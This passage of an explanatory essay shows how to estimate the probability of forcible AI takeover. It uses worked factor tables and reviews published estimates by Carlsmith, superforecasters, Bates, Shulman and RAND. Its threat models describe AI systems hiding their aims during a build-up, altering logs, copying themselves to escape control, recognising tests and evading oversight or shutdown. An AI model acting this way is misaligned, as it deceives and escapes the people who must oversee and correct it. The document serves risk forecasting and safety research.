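The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying so many probabilities is almost certain to give a low result. They answer that their steps are general enough to cover any likely route, and that their probabilities are properly conditional. For example, they assume that a world close to such AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world, but would also face a higher risk of war and of strict regulation, because governments would be frightened.

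Their defence of the method is better than its usual caricature, but the result is still sensitive to the probability given to each step. Suppose they were too pessimistic at every step, and each chance of failure should be half as large, so that 60% becomes 80% and 16% becomes 58%. The product is then about 12%, thirty times higher, and none of the new probabilities sounds extravagant, except perhaps the third. Their low total also depends on a demanding definition, which excludes brilliant AI that is too expensive for ordinary work and AI without robots. Either might still attempt a takeover, so their 0.4% is not an upper limit on A.

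Cautious guesses near the middle make the product too low when the true probabilities are high and too high when they are low. If ten steps each have a true probability of 0.9, their product is 35%, but an estimator who cautiously writes 0.7 for each gets 3%. If the four factors are really 0.05 each and the estimator writes 0.2 because 0.05 sounds extreme, the result is 256 times too high.

### When one fact affects several factors

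The most costly version of the mistake arises when a single unknown affects C, R and H together. Suppose an attempt takes place, and with probability 0.2 the AI is so capable that C, R and H are each 0.9. Otherwise each is 0.1. (These figures are invented.) The average value of each factor is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.26³, or about 1.8%. The right calculation treats the two kinds of AI separately and then combines them:

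0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.1458 + 0.0008 ≈ 14.7%

The first answer is too low by a factor of eight, because most of the AIs that survive the counterstrike are the very capable ones. The chain rule gives the right answer if the estimator updates at each step:

| Stage of the attempt | Chance that the AI is very capable | Chance of passing this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Counterstrike (C) | 20% | 0.26 |
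| Supplies and labour (R) | 69% | 0.65 |
| Holding and expanding resources (H) | 95% | 0.86 |

Before the counterstrike, there is a 20% chance that the AI is very capable. If it survives, that chance rises to 0.18/0.26, or 69%, which raises R from 0.26 to 0.65. The product of 0.26, 0.65 and 0.86 is again 14.7%, apart from rounding. Few people could guess 0.65 and 0.86 directly, so it's easier to estimate C, R and H separately for each kind of AI.

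The gap can widen if weaker systems are more likely to wait. Suppose the 20% now refers to all systems, not only those that make an attempt, and that very capable systems make one with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 0.05. The overall probability of an attempt, A, is then 0.14. The probability of takeover is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9³ plus a negligible amount for the weaker systems, or about 7.3%. Multiplying 0.14 by the three averages gives 0.25%, about thirty times too low.

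Disagreement among experts causes the same problem. If one expert thinks C, R and H are each 0.9 and another thinks they are each 0.1, averaging their answers to each question and then multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging the results gives 36.5%. Murray and colleagues avoid averaging before multiplying by taking all the values in each simulated run from one expert.

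Dependence can also make the true probability lower than the product of the averages. Suppose half of the AIs that attempt a takeover hide on a few scattered machines, with a C of 0.8 but an H of 0.1. The other half rely on large server farms, with a C of 0.2 and an H of 0.6. If R is 1 for both, multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.35, or 17.5%, while the correct figure is 10%. An estimator should therefore ask whether the qualities that help an AI survive the counterstrike would also help it later, or whether a small, hidden AI survives only because it has so few machines to lose.

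## A complete estimate worked through with numbers

Suppose someone wants the probability that AI takes over by force by 31 December 2045. This excludes gradual handover, in which no AI attempts a takeover, and leaves four of the five types of scenario. Every value in the table is invented for illustration. For each type of scenario, C, R and H refer to the kind of AI that would attempt it.

| Scenario | Factor | Illustrative value | Reason |
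|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | A | 0.20 | Agents already reach outside computers without permission, but few would aim at takeover |
| | C | 0.10 | Owners can wipe or disconnect stolen and rented machines once they know about the copies |
| | R | 0.10 | The AI acts before machines can run power stations and chip factories |
| | H | 0.20 | An AI that gets this far is very able, but it owns little equipment |
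| Hidden build-up | A | 0.05 | Machines must run much of industry by 2045, and the AI must hide its aim until then |
| | C | 0.70 | People may notice too late, and the AI may control some of the weapons |
| | R | 0.80 | The AI already runs most of the machines that supply it |
| | H | 0.70 | It begins with a large share of world industry, though some countries may hold out |
| Shelter by a state or faction | A | 0.04 | A government must accept the bargain, and the AI must want more than protection |
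| | C | 0.50 | Striking the AI means attacking a country |
| | R | 0.40 | The protector provides workers and power, but other countries can stop selling it chips |
| | H | 0.30 | The AI has to outgrow hostile neighbours and then its own protector |
| Coercion | A | 0.02 | Few systems would have both a believable threat of mass harm and a reason to make it |
| | C | 0.30 | Some leaders would hold back, while others would strike anyway |
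| | R | 0.20 | Fear has to keep a great many people at work for years |
| | H | 0.30 | The AI still has to build an industry while people prepare their defences |

Multiplying the factors gives a probability for each scenario:

| Scenario | Chance of an attempt (A) | Chance that an attempt succeeds (C × R × H) | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 20% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Hidden build-up | 5% | 39% | 1.96% |
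| Shelter | 4% | 6% | 0.24% |
| Coercion | 2% | 1.8% | 0.04% |
| Sum | | | 2.3% |

Hidden build-up makes up 86% of the total, although a breakout attempt is four times as likely. If these inputs were right, people would probably see breakouts fail, perhaps several times, before they saw anything worse. Those failures would be a poor reason to relax, because they would be only weak evidence about whether a hidden build-up could succeed. They might even be a reason to raise the A for hidden build-up, since they would show that some AI systems aim at takeover.

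### Adding the scenarios

The sum of 2.3% is exact if the estimator followed the earlier rules for classifying futures and counting only the first successful takeover. Otherwise, the estimator may have counted some futures twice, and the sum is only an upper bound.

The largest entry is a lower bound, because takeover by some route is at least as likely as takeover by a particular route. The bounds here are 1.96% and 2.28%, so even complete overlap would hardly matter. Overlap matters much more when the probabilities are large. If two scenarios each have a 40% probability, the chance that at least one happens could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and it is 64% if they are independent.

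Adding the values of A takes more care than adding the final probabilities, because several attempts can happen in the same future. The four values sum to 0.31, so the chance of at least one attempt is at most 31%.

The estimate also needs a line for unlisted scenarios. If the listed scenarios cover 70% of the total probability, the total is 2.28% / 0.7, or about 3.3%. If they cover only half, the total is about 4.6%. Leaving 30% for unlisted scenarios is within the range of a quarter to two-fifths that seemed defensible earlier, while leaving 50% suits someone who finds the chess objection persuasive. Even the 30% share adds about one percentage point, three times as much as breakout, shelter and coercion combined.

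### Which inputs matter most

An estimator can change one input at a time and recalculate the listed total of 2.3%.

| Change | New total | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: C from 0.10 to 0.20 | 2.3% | +0.04 |
| Shelter: A from 0.04 to 0.08 | 2.5% | +0.24 |
| Hidden build-up: C from 0.70 to 1 | 3.1% | +0.84 |
| Hidden build-up: H from 0.70 to 0.35 | 1.3% | −0.98 |
| Hidden build-up: A from 0.05 to 0.10 | 4.2% | +1.96 |

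Doubling C for breakout makes almost no difference, because the AI in that scenario would still fail at the later steps. Doubling A for hidden build-up adds about two percentage points. A has much more room to rise than that scenario's C, R and H, which are already too high to double. Even if all three were 1, the scenario would reach only 5%.

On these inputs, the most useful research would help estimate or reduce A for hidden build-up. Projects could include developing ways to detect concealed aims, building monitoring software that an AI can't subvert, and forecasting how quickly armies will automate. A better estimate of how many escaped copies would survive a counterstrike would be of little use for this purpose, but it might still be worth having because even a failed breakout could kill a great many people.

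Other reasonable inputs would change this ranking. Someone who agrees with Lee that physical work will take decades to automate might set A for hidden build-up at 0.005. The listed total then falls to 0.5%, and shelter becomes the largest scenario. Someone who finds Byrnes's small, solar-powered AI plausible might give breakout a C of 0.3, an R of 0.5 and an H of 0.3. Breakout then rises from 0.04% to 0.9%, which makes the survival of escaped copies worth studying.

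### Revising the estimate when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule says how much a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

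Suppose an audit in 2030 finds that an AI system which several armies use has been altering its own activity logs. The estimator thinks such a finding had a 30% chance of turning up if a hidden build-up is coming, and a 10% chance otherwise, since a system might also alter logs to hide ordinary mistakes. The likelihood ratio is 3. The old odds were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, so the new odds are 0.158. Converting back gives

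A = 0.158 / (1 + 0.158) ≈ 0.14

The probability of takeover by hidden build-up rises from 1.96% to 5.3%, and the listed total rises to 5.7%.

The same evidence can affect other factors. A finding like this would make governments more alert, and if that lowered C from 0.70 to 0.50, the scenario's probability would be 3.8% instead of 5.3%. Keeping the allowance for unlisted scenarios at 30% of the total would give a total of 8.1%, but this assumes that the audit made unlisted routes more likely in the same proportion. If the audit revealed nothing about them, the allowance should stay at its original one percentage point, for a total of about 6.6%.

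An estimator who would raise A after a bad audit has to lower it after a clean one. On the same figures, a clean audit is 70% likely if a hidden build-up is coming and 90% likely if it isn't, so A falls from 0.05 to about 0.04. The fall is small because the estimator expected the audit to miss most hidden build-ups.

People can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Three news stories about one audit are one piece of evidence, but someone who applied the ratio of 3 to each story would multiply the odds by 27 instead of 3 and raise A to 0.59.

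### Ranges instead of single numbers

Nobody knows that A is 0.05 rather than 0.02 or 0.1. A Monte Carlo simulation, the last step in Murray and colleagues' procedure, can account for this uncertainty. The person making the estimate gives each input a range and says how likely the values within it are, and a spreadsheet can then run the simulation.

The mean result is often far above the median, the result that half the runs fall below. For example, suppose each of the four factors is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others.

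| Factors that are 0.9 | Share of runs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |
| One | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| Two | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| Four | 1 in 16 | 66% |

The median is 0.81%, but the mean is 6.25%, nearly eight times as high. A single low factor makes the product small, so most runs give low results and a few give very high ones. Two-thirds of the mean comes from the one run in 16 in which all four factors are high. If the four factors were always all high or all low together, the mean would be 33%.

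The worked estimate could be an average over a spread of this kind. Suppose the estimator gives a 60% chance that the right A for hidden build-up is 0.01 and a 40% chance that it is 0.11. The mean of A is still 0.05, and the mean of the listed total is still 2.3%. But the total is 0.7% in about 60% of runs and 4.6% in the rest, so its median is 0.7%.

The mean is the estimated probability of takeover. In 1,000 imaginary futures drawn this way, about 600 would carry a risk of 0.7% and 400 a risk of 4.6%, so takeover would happen in about 23. The median describes a typical run, and reporting it alongside the mean shows that a few bad possibilities account for most of the risk.

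A simulation can't improve on the ranges that go into it. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty when discussing another step-by-step model of AI catastrophe. Economists often use "risk" for cases where the chances are known, as in roulette, and "uncertainty" for cases where they aren't. An estimator who writes down a range for A is treating uncertainty as if it were risk. Small choices, such as how the computer draws from that range, can then have large effects, and few estimators could say which choice is right. Suppose A lies between 0.001 and 0.2. If the computer draws evenly from that range, the average A is 0.10. If it treats every doubling as equally likely, so that A is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.1 and 0.2, the average is less than 0.04.

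### A published simulation and the replies to it

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), by Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, runs a simulation like this on other people's answers. It adapts a six-step model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith to ask about AI that escapes human control. The steps are that (1) people have strong incentives to build advanced AI, (2) safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, (3) nobody deliberately orders the AI to cause extinction, (4) some systems seek power in harmful ways, (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power, and (6) the result is an existential catastrophe.

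Bates put these questions to readers of three websites where AI risk is a common subject. Of the 42 who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginal experts. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave a risk of 18.7%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, the computer picked a respondent at random separately for each of the six questions and multiplied their answers. The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why people see no sign of alien civilisations. About half the runs gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The mean was about 9.7%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

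The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate one, you convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the root (square root for two estimates, cube root for three) and convert the result back to a probability. Very low estimates pull this mean down a long way. For 1% and 50%, it is about 9%, while the ordinary mean is 25.5%.

The essay won a third prize of $25,000 in a contest for work that might change Open Philanthropy's views. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, according to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Some readers thought this essay had serious faults.

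One fault was the choice of average. A reader pointed out that 7.6% of the runs had a risk above 35%. Those runs alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the ordinary mean, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%. In the comments under Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman said that the headline should have been the ordinary mean. Ted Sanders, co-author of the ten-step estimate of transformative AI, explained why the method suits aliens better. The expected number of alien civilisations can be high even when there is a high chance that there are none. This can't happen with an uncertain probability, because the average of its possible values is the probability.

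Jaime Sevilla, another commenter, defended the geometric mean for combining different forecasters' views, since it has done best in tests on complex events. He thought the core problem was that Bates had treated the answers to the six questions as independent. Mixing one person's first answer with another's second ignores the fact that some people are consistently pessimistic and others consistently optimistic. He would have multiplied each respondent's answers together first and then combined the results.

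Bates had made this comparison in an earlier discussion. Keeping each respondent's answers together raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 2.3% and the ordinary mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%, though missing answers may explain part of the difference. Bates considered the effect too small to invalidate the approach. But 17.3% is close to the 18.7% the simulation was meant to correct, so most of the fall to 1.6% came from using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean.

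The headline estimate was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When a reader asked about them, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Another reader objected that the model requires every step to happen, so it leaves out other routes to catastrophe. This reader added that a model built from alternative routes would give a much higher result and could be just as biased. Bates agreed that the model's structure needed its own analysis.

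The replies don't refute Bates's more useful point that one average can hide very different situations. Bates gives the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns that one bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, so the real risk is about 50% if that electrician wired the house and about 1% otherwise. The owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell.

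For AI, Bates found that the most useful question to settle was whether an AI that sought power could grow strong enough to disempower nearly everyone (roughly C, R and H together). Respondents disagreed widely about it. Non-experts gave humanity about an even chance of stopping such an AI, and experts gave it about one in four. In the worked estimate above, A for hidden build-up mattered most. The two results don't conflict, because doubling an input shows how much the total depends on it, while Bates's comparison also reflects how unsure people are about each input.

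### Checking someone else's estimate

These questions apply to any published probability of AI takeover, including one that comes without a table.

- What event does the number describe, and by what date? Does it assume that an attempt has begun?
- Does each scenario follow the same AI from beginning to end?
- Could one future appear under two headings? If so, treat the sum as an upper bound and the largest entry as a lower one.
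- How much of the total is set aside for unlisted scenarios? If the answer is nothing, try adding 30% and 50% of the new total.
- Which input moves the total most when you change it within a range the estimator would accept? Read the argument for that input first, and spend less time on the others.
- If the numbers came from several people, did the estimator multiply each person's answers before averaging?
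- Is the headline a mean, a median or a geometric mean? If it came from a simulation, look for the share of runs above 10% as well.
- Are there many steps at 60 or 70%, or many routes at 3 or 4%? Halve each step's chance of failure, or divide each route by ten, and see whether the new inputs look any less reasonable than the old ones.
- What finding would make the estimator change the number, and by how much? Someone who can't name one probably has a general impression of the risk and has chosen inputs to match it.

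## What published estimates say and why they differ

Published estimates of the risk from advanced AI run from about 0.1% to more than 77%. Both figures are for an existential catastrophe rather than a takeover, but they have different end dates and count different causes. Most of the well-known estimates are now out of date. They were made from 2021 to 2023, before several AI agents broke into real companies in 2026.

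Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the complaint that people who state a "p(doom)", a personal probability of disaster, are "just giving you their gut feeling". That is fair when someone gives only a number. But some forecasters have published the steps or arguments behind their numbers, so readers can see whether they disagree about A or about C, R and H.

### Carlsmith's six steps

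In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. The six steps in Bates's simulation come from this paper. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

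In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of the same steps. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions about events a few months or years away. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views as a team and revised their answers. The table gives their median probability for each step, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

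| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 25% |
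| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith gave step 3 only 40% because he found it hard to judge. Training hard against any visible power-seeking might remove most of it, and ordinary tests should expose many faults before release. But a system might pretend to be safe, or a company might release one it had doubts about because its competitors were about to do the same.

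He thought step 4 more likely than not, because by then people would be building dangerous systems and some would be tempted to use them. He doubted it mainly because smaller accidents would probably come first and people would react. Companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign treaties, and a bad enough scare could make large-scale bans possible. He pointed out that some countries cut back nuclear power after accidents and that people have not pursued human cloning, largely for ethical reasons.

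He also describes how this process of correction could fail. AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents. Safer methods might cost more, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. And a hostile system might keep behaving well long after its release, until a war or another AI's misbehaviour gave it an opportunity.

A trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought it far from certain that AI systems able to cause that much damage could go on to disempower everyone, so he gave step 5 a probability of only 40%.

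Steps 1 to 4 correspond roughly to A, and step 5 to C, R and H together. The match isn't exact, because AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage by stealing money without aiming at takeover, and because step 5 adds up the power that many separate systems gain. Carlsmith's numbers give 13.5% for the first four steps and 5.4% for takeover.

He asked readers not to rely on these figures. With his lowest and highest plausible values, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps. He also worried that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody had discussed, and that most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already concerned about it.

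In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. His note about the change gives no new values for the steps, so readers can't tell from it why he raised the estimate. Doubling the value for either step 3 or step 5 would have been enough, but doubling step 3 would mean he had changed his mind about A, while doubling step 5 would mean he had changed it about C, R and H.

Other reviewers thought the whole structure lowered the estimate. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, put the probability of disaster above 77%. He gave the first step 85% and thought disaster very likely after that. One of his reasons was that only a narrow range of ability would let an AI do enormous damage but still leave people able to stop it afterwards. If he is right, step 5 nearly follows from step 4. He also thought that survival, not disaster, depends on many things going right.

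The AND/OR question in Barrett and Baum's fault tree is whether safety requires every safeguard to work or only one. In Carlsmith's chain of steps, people can avoid takeover by stopping any one step. That is right if they only have to do so once, but too optimistic if they have to stop a new system every year, unless each probability already covers all the systems built by 2070.

### Where the superforecasters disagree with him

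The probabilities in the two columns are similar for the first four steps combined. The superforecasters' answers imply a 10.4% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's 13.5%. They gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three steps and a lower one for the fourth.

Their answers imply a 0.5% chance of takeover, though, a tenth of his figure. Nearly all of that gap comes from step 5. If they had accepted his 40% there and kept their other answers, their figure would have been 4.2%. So they disagree with him mostly about C, R and H, or whether people could still stop the AI systems responsible after suffering a disaster of this size.

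Step 6 asks how bad permanent disempowerment would be, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. The answer does not affect the probability of takeover, but it more than doubles the gap. Anyone who compares only the headline figures would mistake this disagreement about values for one about what AI can do.

The superforecasters' estimate for all six steps happening was also higher than their separate answers suggest, at 1%, which is five times the product in the table. Part of the gap may arise because the median of each forecaster's product needn't equal the product of the group's medians, and people may also judge a whole story differently from its parts. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human breadth of ability, would arrive by 2070. If it did, they saw a 6% chance that AI out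 of human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, so a later deadline and a less specific description of how the catastrophe would happen together more than doubled their answer.

Carlsmith changed his mind only a little after seeing these results. The superforecasters' written reasons mostly hadn't persuaded him, and he pointed out that superforecasters have less of a track record on questions decades away. But he accepted that their lower numbers had to make him less confident in his view if higher ones would have made him more confident.

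### Shulman's one in four or one in five

Carl Shulman told Patel in 2023 that he would put the probability of forcible takeover at "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. Christiano's 22% for takeover, from the same year, falls in that range. Shulman's estimate covers an overthrow of the world's governments by force or trickery, but not futures in which people willingly share their society with AI. He might have said 10% in the 2000s, because he expected there would be 40 or 50 years to prepare.

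Shulman's figure has no end date, while Carlsmith's stops at 2070 and includes a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems by then. Assuming that they can be built by 2070 raises Carlsmith's original figure for takeover from 5.4% to 8.3%, which is still well under half of Shulman's.

Patel was surprised that Shulman, who could describe so many routes to takeover, wasn't more pessimistic. Shulman's reasons are mostly about A. Dangerous AI will develop out of weaker systems, which are worse at telling when they could get away with misbehaving. Developers can set up situations that tempt a system to cheat, and train it against any cheating they catch. He compares this with hunger, a crude signal that still leads people roughly towards the food they need. Developers can apply far more pressure than evolution did, and they can look inside the system for signs of lying.

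If some systems turn out hostile anyway, Shulman thinks people may get a second chance. While people still control the servers, they could make AI systems they don't trust work on better ways to detect and correct bad aims. Those systems would be trying to escape human control at the same time, so people would have to make progress faster than the AIs did. He finds this frightening but thinks people might succeed.

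AIs plotting a takeover would also be in a very difficult position. Training rewards them for output that humans rate highly, which would include a good plan for suppressing a robot rebellion or evidence that exposes a conspiracy. Human plotters have never had to keep giving the authorities this kind of help. Patel objected that a man who is shocked every time a lie detector goes off learns to lie better. Shulman answered that people beat polygraphs by controlling outward signs such as sweating, whereas developers could examine an AI's internal workings and have it propose experiments that would expose it.

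Shulman's answer depends on the internal tests working and on AI systems being unsure when people are watching. Jackson and colleagues have since reported that models sometimes recognise tests, which makes the second condition less likely to hold. Shulman weighs these hopes against the AIs' intelligence, weak computer security, and how little time people may have if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

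Shulman did not break his figure into factors, but we can calculate the A it would require for a given C × R × H. If most attempts came after a hidden build-up, making C × R × H 0.8, A would have to be 25 to 31%. If C × R × H were instead 40%, the probability Carlsmith gave step 5, A would have to be 50 to 63%.

### Two attempts to make forecasters agree

The largest comparison of forecasters and specialists, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and disease, so they aren't estimates of AI takeover.

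*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a forecasting tournament in which specialists were more pessimistic than the other participants, especially about the long-run danger from AI. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other. One participant later said that their subgroup had barely argued and that people had put less effort into the numbers than readers might assume. If that was common, the tournament provides little evidence about whether good arguments can change minds.

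The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried a smaller and more intensive version in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

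| Median probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress looked even less useful.

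The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The 2026 experiment in which an AI agent copied itself onto other machines is the kind of demonstration they had in mind, though the agent used tools that researchers had built for it. The concerned group cared more about whether research on controlling AI's aims was succeeding. The same evidence would therefore often change one group's views but not the other's. Both groups also expected to learn a great deal from whether their own peers changed their minds.

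The two sides were closer on some other questions than on their headline estimates. Both thought AI would very likely exceed human thinking in nearly all economically important fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Many sceptics found their own numbers worryingly high.

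The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, while the sceptics gave 2450. Some sceptics argued that severe harm would require strong physical abilities as well as intelligence, and that many jobs would still need people. This is close to Lee's position in his debate with Cotra, and it lowers R for any attempt this century.

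The Forecasting Research Institute names three other sources of disagreement between the groups. They differed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, which is part of A, and about how well society would respond, which affects both A and C. They also differed about whether killing every human would remain hard for an advanced AI, which matters much less for takeover than for extinction.

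These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they put more trust in arguments with several steps. One reader suggested that they had little choice but to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even though they may be necessary, and that people who have built their lives around a danger have more to lose by changing their minds about it.

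The second reader is right to be suspicious of a long argument. But the sceptics' low figure also depends on the assumption that the pace of past change is a good guide to a world where AI is better than people at nearly all mental work. The sceptics themselves gave a 90% chance that such AI would exist by 2100.

### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asks about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI. Such a catastrophe is a clearer event than "doom", but it is not the same as takeover.

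The panel's forecasts of AI progress suggest how the older estimates might change with updated timelines. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), the median superforecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2047. That implies a chance of about 40% by 2047. The superforecasters who reviewed the six steps in 2023 gave 40% by 2070. The comparison is rough because the groups and definitions differ, but it suggests an earlier arrival.

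Earlier arrival makes step 1 more likely, but even if step 1 were certain, Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate for 2070 would rise only to 7.9%. Earlier arrival would raise the estimate more through the later steps, because people would have less time to prepare and the systems would have more years to act before the deadline.

The superforecasters on the panel also expect faster progress than the experts on one measure. They think that by 2028 AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The experts say 2030 and the public says 2037. A low estimate of the danger therefore needn't come from low expectations of AI's abilities.

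An online survey of about 60 self-selected people came closer to asking about takeover, with a question on how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question didn't specify a cause, so it also covered a gradual handover or an extinction unrelated to AI. People who choose to answer such a survey are probably more worried than those who don't.

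Estimates for the next year or two can rest on firmer evidence. Axios reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some recent incidents resemble the behaviour people fear. The judgement supports a very low probability for 2026, but anyone estimating the probability for 2045 has to forecast how fast those abilities will improve.

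### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer led the 2025 RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Forecasters often give AI a 0 to 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, but his team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy, so they gave no probability. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

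The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, asked whether an AI could kill everyone and did not consider whether it would want to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the study a wargame, but Vermeer describes it as an analysis of physical limits. The study is separate from the Robot Insurgency exercise. The team looked at three ways an AI might kill everyone.

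Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the impact that ended the dinosaurs.

Pathogens are a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them too. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

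The third route was geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to produce them on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

The verdict in Scientific American is that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need four things:

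- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people once society began to collapse

The first belongs to A. The second resembles the part of H about getting resources. The third affects both C and R, and the fourth is R for an AI that can no longer rely on human labour. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

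The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to inform the public about such dangers, replied that the study should have examined how an AI could take control rather than how it could cause extinction. A conqueror seldom needs to kill everyone to rule. Nine million Dutch people came under German occupation in 1940 after bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later if it wanted to, by any means and with no deadline. The group also objected that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three routes that people had already thought of.

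One of the group's readers replied that this criticism unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. Another said that an AI would still have a limited number of tools, and asked for an example of a route the study had missed. Both replies are fair defences of the study, but it still doesn't estimate the probability of takeover, because an AI could fail to kill the last few hundred thousand people and still rule them.

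The Rotterdam example supports the Observatory's argument less than it seems to. The German army was already in the country when the bombs fell. Relatively few deaths were enough to force a surrender, but armies from outside drove the Germans out five years later. For an AI takeover to be irreversible, nobody anywhere could be left with the ability to remove the AI from power as the Allies removed the Germans, and C, R and H cover this requirement.

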